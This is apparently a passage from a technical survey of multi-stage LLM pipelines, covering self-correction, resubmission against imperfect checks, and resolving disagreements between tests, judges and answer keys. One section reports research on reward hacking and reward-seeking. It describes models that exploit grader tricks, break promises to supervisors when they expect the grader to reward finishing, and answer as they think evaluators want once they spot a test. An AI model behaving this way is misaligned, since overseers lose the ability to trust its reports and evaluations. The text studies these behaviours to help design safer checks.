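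An author can also misjudge a critique because a word has changed meaning between stages. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, gives the example of a system that must recommend a drug dose and name the previous one, so that the patient can return to it if there are side effects. The patient's record lists a current dose of 20 mg and a previous dose of 15 mg. The draft recommends 25 mg, with a return to 20 mg if necessary. This is right, because 20 mg is the dose before the proposed change. The reviewer, relying on the record's "Previous Dose" field, says the patient should return to 15 mg instead.

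Ekekezie wrote ten cases of this type, each in three versions, and asked models whether the reviewer's objection was right. The score was the average of how often a model accepted valid objections and how often it rejected mistaken ones, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 15.6% without extended reasoning and 94.2% at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 94% at every setting.

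The models only had to judge the objection, so the results don't show how often they would write the wrong dose in a revised draft. The problem is still easy to avoid, because a draft that says "return to 20 mg, the dose before this change" means the same thing at every stage.

### Can models correct themselves?

Tanveer's self-review results are relevant to a dispute that began with two papers from 2023. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues reported that models improved their outputs by repeatedly criticising and revising them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues found that reasoning did not improve, and often got worse, when models reviewed their own answers without outside feedback.

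Reitich re-examines a result from Jie Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it revised its answers. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 must have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones. To keep its score at 191, it would have had to fix wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it spoiled correct ones. The result therefore provides little evidence about tasks on which a model initially makes many more errors.

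The score rose to 195 when the researchers used the answer key to revise only the wrong answers, which corresponds to φ = 0 in the formula. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the dispute, likewise concludes that self-correction works well when reliable outside feedback is available.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested models that debated in groups of three or reviewed their own answers. Across 14 combinations of model, task and method, 53% to 94% of the revised answers were wrong.

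Accuracy can rise even when most changed answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower it. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. When copies of a very small Llama model debated school mathematics problems, 94% of the changed answers were wrong, and accuracy fell from 42% to 33%.

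The damage to correct answers matters more, and the paper seems to understate it. Nilayam and colleagues say that less than 2% of all changes were to correct answers, but their figures for GPT-4.1's self-review on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, are inconsistent with this. GPT-4.1 changed 21.7% of its answers, and about a third of the new ones were right, which alone would have raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. Accuracy instead fell by 2 points, from 66.5% to 64.5%, so GPT-4.1 must have spoiled correct answers worth 9.4 points, or about 43% of all its changes. In the formula's terms, it spoiled 14% of correct answers and repaired 22% of wrong ones, when it needed to repair 28% to break even.

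Nilayam and colleagues ran their models without extended reasoning, so newer reasoning models may do better, but the evidence is mixed. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), models classified astronomical alerts and then reconsidered the answers they were least sure of. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected a significant number of wrong answers and made no correct ones wrong. GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting changed 18.75% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 8.6 points, but the sample was so small that the gain could be due to chance.

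*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 248 decisions from real research projects. Each model chose between an AI agent's proposed plan and a senior researcher's correction, then had two chances to reconsider without feedback.

| Stage | Wrong choices corrected | Correct choices spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | – | – | 39.2% |
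| First review | 422 (28%) | 302 (31%) | 44.0% |
| Second review | 264 (19%) | 305 (28%) | 42.3% |

In one case, a small language model scored zero on several groups of coding tasks. Claude Opus 5 first chose to repeat the test with a larger model. On its first review, it named the scoring program, which was faulty, as a possible cause, but on its second it again chose to repeat the test with a larger model.

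These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because Sun and colleagues kept mainly cases on which models' answers varied. There were also only two options, so every change either corrected an error or introduced one. Still, the results show that strong reasoning models can reason their way from a correct decision to a wrong one when they have no new information about which is right.

### Repair or start again

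Changing only the faulty part of an output protects the parts that were already right. *Solvita* (2026), which describes a system for programming contests, compared patching a program with rewriting it from scratch, allowing up to eight attempts either way. With GPT-5.4, patching solved 82.4% of the problems in one benchmark and rewriting solved 75.8%. Patching did better on every benchmark, because rewrites often broke something that the previous version got right.

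In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) make the repair even more local by correcting a model while it is still writing. Software reads each equation as the model completes it and compares the values of the two sides. If they differ, the software deletes everything after the faulty step, adds a note with the two values, and lets the model continue. Accuracy on symbolic mathematics rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points across three open models, which wrote only 6% to 7% more text. The method can't detect that a model has misread the question if its calculations are correct.

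But some drafts aren't worth repairing. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) reports an experiment with ten wrong Lean proofs of the same theorem. A model tried to repair each one in five separate runs of up to 32 steps. It usually fixed some of them within a few steps and rarely fixed others at all. The result depended more on the starting proof than on chance variation between runs.

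*Prover Agent* (2025) found much the same. Repairing the best of one or ten drafts did worse than writing new proofs, even after 100 repair steps. But once writing more new proofs stopped helping, repairing the best of 50 or 100 drafts proved more theorems. Drawing many new samples has risks when the check is imperfect, but here Lean determined whether a proof was valid.

A pipeline therefore needs a way to judge how serious an error is. *CyberCorrect* (2026) describes a system that scores the severity of each error. The system has the model make a minimal edit if the score is 0.7 or lower, and rewrite everything from the faulty step onwards if it is higher.

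### Checking the new version and keeping the old one

The revised patch has to pass every check again, including those the first version passed, because a new leap-year rule could bring back the original crash. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a patch the judge has rejected goes back to the automatic checks before the judge sees it again. If an accepted patch makes the system fail cases it used to pass, another model diagnoses those cases, and the patch's author has to repair the original fault without breaking them. In Rethlas, a system for mathematical proofs described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a verifier with a fresh context judges each version. The system accepts a proof only when the verifier reports no critical errors and no gaps.

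Tanveer's results show how important it is to check answers again after revision. Of the 59 answers that self-review had rejected, 35 were wrong after revision, as were 15 of the 28 that the other reviewer had rejected. With the costs assumed in the earlier example, revision stopped being worthwhile once about 4% of revised outputs were released with errors.

The second check's acceptances are also less reliable, because a smaller share of the outputs it receives are correct. If it were as good as Check A in the earlier examples, about 84% of the answers it accepted from the original 100 would be correct, compared with about 77% of those it accepted from the 59 revised ones. Even that assumes its error rates stay the same on revised answers.

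If a pipeline keeps the earlier version, it can undo a bad revision. If it always picked the better version, δ would be zero and revision could never lower accuracy. The system in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* replaces its current proof only if a model that sees both proofs and their compiler errors rates the revision better. A reviewer that wrongly rejected the first version would probably compare the two poorly, since it may be biased toward whichever version follows its advice. Where tests exist, they are a better basis for the comparison.

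### When to stop

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows what happens over many rounds if the repair and spoiling rates stay constant. Accuracy approaches a limit of

ρ*r* / (ρ*r* + φδ)

Tanveer's self-review repaired 18.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 5.8% of correct ones. If those rates held in every round, accuracy would approach a limit of about 76%, which is also the starting accuracy at which one round breaks even. Each round would close about a quarter of the remaining gap, taking accuracy from 52% to 58%, then 63% and 66%. A model that started above 76% would become less accurate at the same rates.

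In practice the rates change, because the easiest errors tend to be corrected first. At the rates from Sun and colleagues' first review, accuracy would have been 46% after the second, but it fell to 42.3%. Song found that adding rounds of review can also produce more false objections than real ones.

Many systems stop after three rounds. *SAFEdit* (2026), which describes a code-editing system, justifies this limit by citing earlier findings that further rounds bring diminishing returns. None of this evidence shows that three is the right number. A better way to set the limit is to use a sample with known answers, count how many wrong answers each round fixes and how many right answers it spoils, and stop at the round that starts to spoil more than it fixes.

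*CyberCorrect* adds other reasons to stop. Its system ends the loop when the errors stop getting less severe, and returns to the previous version if they become clearly worse. If the answer alternates between two versions, it picks the one with the lower error score.

If an output still fails after the last allowed revision, the pipeline has to reject it or refer it to someone, since being the latest version doesn't make it correct. The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* stops after three failed attempts and restores the last version known to work. During those attempts, the model that revises the output has access to all the earlier objections, which helps it avoid repeating mistakes. It can also learn from them what the judge will accept, whether or not the work has improved.

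## Resubmitting until something passes

A generator can get past a check by trying again, even if it learns nothing from its rejections. Suppose the tests pass one in ten wrong calendar patches, and the model can write only wrong ones. If it writes twenty different patches, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. To keep that chance below 5%, the tests could pass no more than about one in 390 wrong patches.

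### The chance of ending with a correct output

Suppose each attempt starts afresh, without a critique of the last one, and the pipeline stops at the first output that passes. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the share of correct outputs that pass, and *f* the false acceptance rate. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability *a* = τ*p*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). (In earlier formulas, *a* stood for the false acceptance rate.)

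The pipeline ends with a correct output on attempt *k* if it rejects the first *k* − 1 attempts, which has probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ⁻¹, and then accepts a correct one, which has probability *a*. Adding these chances over *N* attempts gives

chance of a correct accepted output = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The second factor is the chance that anything passes, and *a*/*s* is the precision of acceptance. With *p* = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, *a* is 0.18 and *s* is 0.26.

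| Attempts allowed | Correct output accepted | Wrong output accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 2 | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| 5 | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 0.2% |

Precision is 69% in every row, so success cannot exceed 69% however many attempts the pipeline allows. With one attempt, most failures leave the user with no answer, but with twenty, almost all of them leave the user with a wrong answer that has passed a check.

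If the check never passes a wrong output, *a*/*s* is 1 and the only drawback of extra attempts is the computing time they take. This is why repeated attempts work so well with a proof checker, provided the formal statement is right. For other checks, Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most *N* × *f*. With ten attempts and a check that passes one wrong output in a thousand, the success rate therefore falls by at most one percentage point.

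### Each rejection suggests a harder task

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes late acceptances less reliable than early ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, explain this with a model that has two types of task, easy and hard. They set its values to match Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. The generator solves them 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

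The generator rarely fails the tests on an easy task, so a rejection is strong evidence that the task is hard.

| Attempt, after earlier rejections | Chance that the task is hard | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |
| Much later | Nearly 100% | 37% |

From the third attempt on, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong release does as much harm as a correct one does good, the pipeline should stop after two attempts. If the harm is more than about five times the good, the pipeline shouldn't use this generator at all.

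Stroebl and colleagues also measured the best number of attempts directly. They drew 200 programs per task from each model, checked them with HumanEval's original tests, and judged correctness with a much larger set called HumanEval+. When releasing a wrong program did four times as much harm as releasing a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. For some models, many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm, because the share of wrong programs rose slowly.

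One program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals, so 2.5 became 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Some weaker models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because even their accepted programs were correct less often. These are old models and simple tasks, and poor tests caused much of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. Better tests would raise the limit on a pipeline's accuracy but would not remove it.

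### Having a correct answer and choosing it

Iyengar extends the formula to tasks of varying difficulty, multiple generators and checks with correlated errors. Variation in difficulty matters a great deal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct on 27% of its attempts at 128 competition problems from MATH. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

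With many more attempts, at least one answer was correct on 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only about 43%. More attempts can't fix this, because on many problems the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

Many systems instead submit the output with the highest score. With more attempts, that output is more likely to come from the top of the scale, so success increasingly depends on how accurate the top scores are. Suppose 1% of outputs score 10 and are all wrong, perhaps because they exploit a flaw in the scoring. Another 20% score 9, and 90% of those are correct. The rest score lower and are almost all wrong. Choosing the highest score succeeds 59% of the time with five attempts and 73% with twenty, but only 33% with a hundred, because by then at least one output has usually scored 10.

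A scorer can do well on one type of question and badly on another. Iyengar used scores from Weaver, the system that weights many models' verdicts, to choose among 4 to 64 answers. The chosen answers were right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when judges chose. On the hard science questions of GPQA, Weaver's choices were right only about 43% of the time, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per answer. In its developers' test, Weaver did much better on part of GPQA with a newer Llama model writing the answers, so its usefulness may also depend on which model writes them.

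### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

Every judge call uses computing power that could have gone to another attempt. If an attempt and a judge call each use one unit, a budget of 16 units covers eight attempts with one call each, or four attempts with three calls each. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, chooses between such options using a labelled pilot, which is a sample of tasks with several attempts at each and a record of which attempts were correct.

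From the pilot, SPLIT estimates how solve rates vary between tasks, how often the check errs, and how far the generators fail on the same tasks. It then uses the formula to predict the success rate of each option that fits the budget and picks the best. On tasks outside the pilot, it came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. "Always use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on MATH, where the smallest budgets couldn't pay for even one attempt by the large model. (The check in that experiment was simulated.)

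How strict a check should be also depends on the number of attempts. In a test with an AI agent that fixes software bugs, the agent solved 32.5% of the tasks when it had one attempt and its patch was released unchecked. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 from a model judge lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. SPLIT therefore used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter check for four or more.

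That advice would be dangerous for a pipeline that releases outputs without further review. SPLIT maximises the number of correct submissions and counts a wrong submission and no submission as equally bad. A designer who thinks a wrong release is worse than no release should subtract a penalty for wrong releases from the predicted success rate before choosing, which would favour stricter checks and fewer attempts.

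### New generators, new error rates

The pilot has to use the same generator as the pipeline. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small, weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by solve rate was almost the same as the ranking by this false acceptance rate.

A likely reason is that a weak model's program often fails on ordinary inputs, which any test suite will catch. A strong model handles those, so more of its mistakes involve rare inputs that the suite leaves out. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect with model judges, where strong models' wrong mathematical answers look more like solutions.

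Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but the two measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues found that a smaller share of a weak model's passing programs are correct, while Iyengar found that a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs pass. Both can be true because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose Vicuna-7B is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85% (these rates are invented), and all correct programs pass. At Iyengar's false acceptance rates, about 88% of Vicuna's accepted programs and 95% of GPT-4o's would be correct.

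An upgrade can therefore improve a pipeline's output while making its check much weaker. This matters most on tasks the new model still can't solve. With five attempts at such a task, the chance of accepting a wrong output would be about 7% at Vicuna's rate and 84% at GPT-4o's.

Adjusting the pass mark can remove the problem for checks that give a score. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a large and a small Llama model under 19 scoring models. Sixteen of the 19 passed the large model's wrong answers more often when the pass mark was the same for both. Only 9 did when Iyengar set the pass mark separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A test suite has no pass mark to adjust, so fixing the problem there requires new tests.

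### When the check trains the generator

In reinforcement learning, resubmission permanently changes the model. The model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of output more common. Whether this improves the model depends on which wrong outputs the grader passes.

The generator in the first table is right 20% of the time. Suppose each round of training makes it reproduce its accepted outputs in the proportions in which they passed. If every wrong output has the same 10% chance of passing, each round multiplies the odds of a correct output by nine, and after two rounds 95% of outputs are correct.

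Suppose instead that a tenth of the wrong outputs use a trick that always passes, while the others never pass. The false acceptance rate is still 10%, and after one round 69% of outputs are correct. But all the remaining wrong outputs now use the trick, so the false acceptance rate has risen to 100%. Because the check also rejects 10% of correct work, the trick becomes more common with each round. After nine rounds it is more common than correct work, and after twenty only 23% of outputs are correct. Real training is less tidy, but a developer can't judge from a check's average error rate whether the check is safe to train against.

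In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) describe training an auditor at Anthropic, a model that investigates other models for hidden bad behaviour. This is a form of adversarial review. Two grading schemes that scored each investigation on its own failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Asking a judge to compare two investigations of the same model worked better. In their best set-up, half of the training used models with no planted bad behaviour, and they found that some such cases were needed to keep false alarms low. A trained auditor matched a much larger model on their combined measure.

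A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards, which is more general than learning a particular trick. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from "reward-hacking", which means getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. If a model considers faking a test result, but produces acceptable output only because it expects the grader to detect a fake, it is seeking reward without hacking.

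Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to measure this tendency. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty, and in the other's, the two preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

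| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues trained these beliefs into the model because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average tendency to side with the grader also rose during the run, although the strength of the trend varied. The released o3 had safety training, so the results don't show how it behaves.

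The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

Where the habit does appear, it could plausibly spread because working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, while a narrower trick helps on only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

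If that is right, adding more kinds of tasks, a common remedy for narrow tricks, could encourage reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues give another reason to doubt this remedy. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets the same reward as one motivated to do what its developers intended, so training cannot favour the second.

### Held-out checks, rotating tests and limits

A held-out check plays no part in training the generator or choosing among its attempts. Stroebl and colleagues could identify the wrong programs only because they kept the larger test suite out of the selection. If they had used HumanEval's original tests both to accept programs and to judge whether they were correct, every accepted program would have counted as correct.

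Suppose the pipeline allows five attempts, as in the first table, and then runs the accepted output through an independent check as good as Check A in the earlier examples. Correct releases fall from 54% to 51% of tasks, wrong ones fall from 24% to 5%, and precision rises from 69% to 91%. These figures assume the pipeline stops if the output fails the final check. If it sends the task back for more attempts instead, the final check becomes part of the loop. With unlimited attempts, wrong releases would rise to almost 9%, and the pipeline would have no check outside the loop to reveal them.

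A held-out check can miss the same mistakes as the first check. It also can't show how a reward-seeking model behaves when it believes nobody is checking. Some of the models Højmark and colleagues studied recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

Rotating the tests, so that each attempt gets a different selection, makes it harder for a generator to fit its output to tests it has already seen. But rotation can also let a bad output through by luck. If a patch fails one test in a pool of ten, and the pipeline runs three of them at random on each submission, the patch has a 70% chance of passing each time. If it is submitted unchanged three times, it has a 97% chance of passing at least once. A pipeline that rotates tests should therefore keep every failure on record against that output and run the whole pool before release.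 The same applies to a model judge whose verdict varies from call to call. Neither Stroebl and colleagues nor Iyengar measured how much rotation helps.

The simplest defence is to limit the number of attempts. The limit should be lower when releasing a wrong output would do more harm. It has to cover all attempts at a task, since ten agents with five attempts each make fifty attempts in total. Tasks that reach the limit can go to a person or a stronger model.

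When a pipeline has many tasks, the order of attempts also matters. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, recommend trying every task once, then retrying the failures in another round. They prove that this beats any other way of dividing independent attempts, as long as correct outputs pass the check more often than wrong ones. On a set of real software faults, it needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve as many tasks as working on each one until it was solved. That is a weak baseline, because a single impossible task can use up all its attempts.

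Meir and colleagues count only correct accepted outputs, so we can't tell from their result when to stop resubmitting. Later rounds contain mostly hard tasks, on which accepted outputs are least likely to be correct. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the check is perfect, the average chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. This chance falls from 50% on the first attempt to 10% after eight failures.

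The pipeline can use this information only if it keeps its failed attempts. If it recorded only that a program passed the tests, a program accepted on the third attempt would look as reliable as one accepted on the first.

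## When stages disagree and who decides

Suppose a new calendar patch passes the tests but the judge fails it. A rule that weighs the verdicts will produce a decision, but it relies on the assumption that one of the checks made a chance mistake, which is only one of four common causes of disagreement.

When a date-handling patch passes its tests but a judge rejects it, the judge may have misread the code. Both verdicts may also be right, if the tests check dates and the judge objects that the patch duplicates a leap-year function elsewhere in the program. The tests may rely on a table that wrongly lists 29 February 2100 as valid. Or the request may not specify which calendar to use for old dates. 29 February 1900, for example, was a real date in Russia, which kept the Julian calendar until 1918. Another vote might expose a misreading, but it can't correct the table or show which calendar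 the user wanted.

### When a check is simply wrong

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 test of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent whose verifier accepts each proof, sends it for revision or has the agent start again. The agent attempted 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Mathematicians then graded the responses that the verifier had accepted.

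| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Responses the verifier passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Responses the mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct responses | 63 |
| Correct responses to the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 responses the verifier passed, 137 had fundamental flaws, so its precision was 31.5%. Precision was bound to be low on problems that an agent can rarely solve. The verifier was still useful because the team had too few experts to read 700 responses. The mathematicians graded only what it passed, so the study doesn't show how many correct solutions it rejected. Most of the initial graders worked quickly and outside their own fields, so some of their verdicts may be wrong.

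The other 50 technically correct responses were valid proofs that answered the wrong question, so a better proof verifier would have passed them too.

Anyone investigating whether a check has made a mistake should first confirm that both stages examined the same version of the output and that both finished. A failed search is easy to mistake for an error in the output. Chen and colleagues note that software may fail to prove two formal statements equivalent because it didn't search for long enough. The investigator should then find the exact step or input behind the rejection and check it separately from the reviewer's argument. If it doesn't justify the rejection, the investigator should discard the verdict and look for other outputs that the check rejected for the same reason.

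One of Aletheia's failures shows how specific this evidence can be. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians released in February 2026 before publishing the solutions. A Gemini model marked one proof as fixable and revised it, but experts then found a critical flaw. The proof used a rule about Euler characteristics (numbers that describe shapes) without showing that the shapes met the rule's finiteness conditions. Anyone with the right training can check this objection without having to trust whoever raised it.

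### When the checks measure different things

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults, uses tests to decide whether a patch works. People who maintain software also have to decide whether to merge a patch, meaning to add it to the program's code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two decisions. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.)

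Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, reports that the maintainers' merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate.

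Maintainers sometimes reject good patches. To measure how often, METR's researchers mixed known-good patches into the review as a baseline, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*. If maintainers accepted 80% of those and 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests (invented figures), dividing 40 by 80 would give a corrected acceptance rate of 50%. METR's estimate that roughly half of the passing patches would fail review already includes this correction.

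The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, breaking other parts of the program and failing to do what the patch was mainly for. Only code quality is clearly something other than what the tests measure. In the other cases the patch didn't work properly, and the tests missed it. A developer who dismissed these rejections as matters of taste would therefore release some broken code.

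The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their patches after feedback. The study shows that passing the tests didn't make a patch ready to merge, but not how many patches the agents could have made acceptable with a round of revision.

The developers can diagnose this kind of disagreement by writing one sentence for each verdict that states what it would establish if it were right. "The patch returns the right date for every tested year" and "the patch duplicates an existing function" can both be true. The developers then have to decide whether duplication should block a release. If it should, it needs its own criterion and verdict, so that nobody overlooks it when the test results are good.

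### When the answer key is wrong

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and used a program to compare the results with answers supplied by experts. Several answers from the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the coding tool Codex, at first seemed wrong. When the team consulted the experts, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in every disputed case, and its score rose to 49 out of 50.

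Two other questions had not fully specified their conventions, so the team widened the answer key to allow the ones the agents had chosen. This is reasonable if the question permits each convention, but widening a key to fit the answers risks accepting mistakes.

Tests used as a reference can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from real software projects can be so strict that they fail a different but equally good solution, because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

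The best way to tell whether an answer key is wrong is to have someone solve the disputed case again without seeing the key or the model's output, preferably by another method. An expert who has already seen the model's answer may be swayed by it, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a good reason to recheck the key but not to change it, because models often share errors.

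After correcting an answer key, the pipeline has to grade every output again, including those it had marked correct. An answer that matches a wrong key causes no disagreement, so nobody has a reason to look at it.

### When the question has two readings

Many of Aletheia's 50 valid but useless proofs came from unclear questions. The agent often hadn't received the database's definitions and chose another accepted meaning of a technical term. Some problems had lost a condition when somebody copied them. In one case, the copy was accurate, but Erdős's own published statement was flawed. Feng and colleagues found that checking the intended meaning and searching for earlier solutions took more work than checking the proofs. Eight of the 13 useful answers were already in the literature.

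The standard for acceptance can also be unclear. Aletheia submitted solutions to six of the ten First Proof problems, and the experts consulted unanimously accepted five. On the sixth, Problem 8, three outside specialists accepted the proof, but a mathematician at Google had reservations, so the team asked for more opinions. Five of seven experts accepted it, and the other two thought it lacked necessary detail.

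None of the seven panel members reported an error in the argument. Feng and colleagues concluded that the panel agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about what the standard, "publishable after minor revisions", meant. A bigger panel would have given a more precise vote count without making the phrase any clearer. Aletheia's developers also organised this assessment themselves and chose the better of two versions' solutions for each problem.

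First Proof had no formal grading rules for its first set. For the second, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, had two or three expert referees grade each of 39 AI solutions without knowing which system wrote it. When referees were unsure whether an error needed minor or major revision, the editors told them to choose minor if they were confident enough in a competent mathematician's ability to fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below "minor revisions", however badly written.

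Unstated conventions cause the same trouble for model reviewers. In another First Proof problem, experts assume that certain groups are linear, which isn't true in general. Sun found that a model checker could easily report this assumption as a flaw, and added the assumption to the problem statement before testing the checker on a proof with a real error.

If each reviewer writes down how they interpreted the question and the standard before anyone discusses the verdict, it usually becomes clear when either is ambiguous. If their interpretations differ, the reviewers check the output against each one. Then whoever is responsible for the task chooses an interpretation, and the pipeline records it.

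### Ways to settle a disagreement

Once the cause is known, a pipeline can choose among several ways to reach a decision.

| Method | When it works well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed precedence, so that one check always prevails | That check is much more reliable on the disputed point | It repeats the same mistake every time |
| A test on which the two verdicts predict different results | The dispute is about something observable | The test needs an agreed specification |
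| A third reviewer | The reviewers rarely make the same mistakes | It adds little evidence if the reviewer is weak |
| Return for revision | The fault is local and easy to fix | It can spoil a correct output |
| A human ruling | The question is unclear or involves priorities | It is slow, and the person may defer to a model |

A test designed to settle the dispute is usually the best choice when one exists. If the judge thinks the calendar patch hides the crash by returning today's date, and the adversarial reviewer thinks it calculates the right one, the developers can settle the matter with one run on a date other than today. Another hundred ordinary tests might not settle it, because both reviewers could expect the patch to pass them all.

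For written proofs, a second agent can check the alleged error instead. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes OSVerify, in which one agent flags possible errors and another checks them. In each of 11 OpenAI papers, OSVerify found mistakes that an internal OpenAI model had overlooked. The author, who helped develop related systems, presents these as selected case studies, so they don't give an error rate.

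A third opinion is weaker evidence than it may seem. In the earlier example with independent errors, 57 correct outputs and 56 wrong ones passed Check A but failed Check B. If Check C, which passes 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, then passes one of these outputs, the chance that it is correct rises from 50% to 67%. Two of the three checks have now passed the output, but 67% is still far below the 95% required for acceptance under the costs assumed earlier.

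Better reviewers make a third opinion more useful. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, assigned most problems to two experts in the relevant field and had a third settle their disagreements. Its graders gave full credit to valid proofs that differed from the reference. In *RMA* (2026), which tests a mathematics agent, experts graded solutions independently, in random order and without system names, and could decline problems outside their expertise. Letting experts decline such problems makes them less likely to guess when casting a deciding vote.

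Revision can avoid having to settle the dispute. If a reviewer thinks a proof skips a step and the author can add two lines, arguing over whether the original was acceptable is a waste of time. But revision is a poor response when the answer key is wrong, because the author would have to make a correct answer wrong to pass.

### When a test should overrule a judge

A grounded check should overrule a judge if the dispute is about something the check measures, people have agreed on the specification, and the check ran properly. If a judge approves the calendar patch but the patch accepts 29 February 2100, which doesn't exist, the judge is wrong, even if other judges approve it too.

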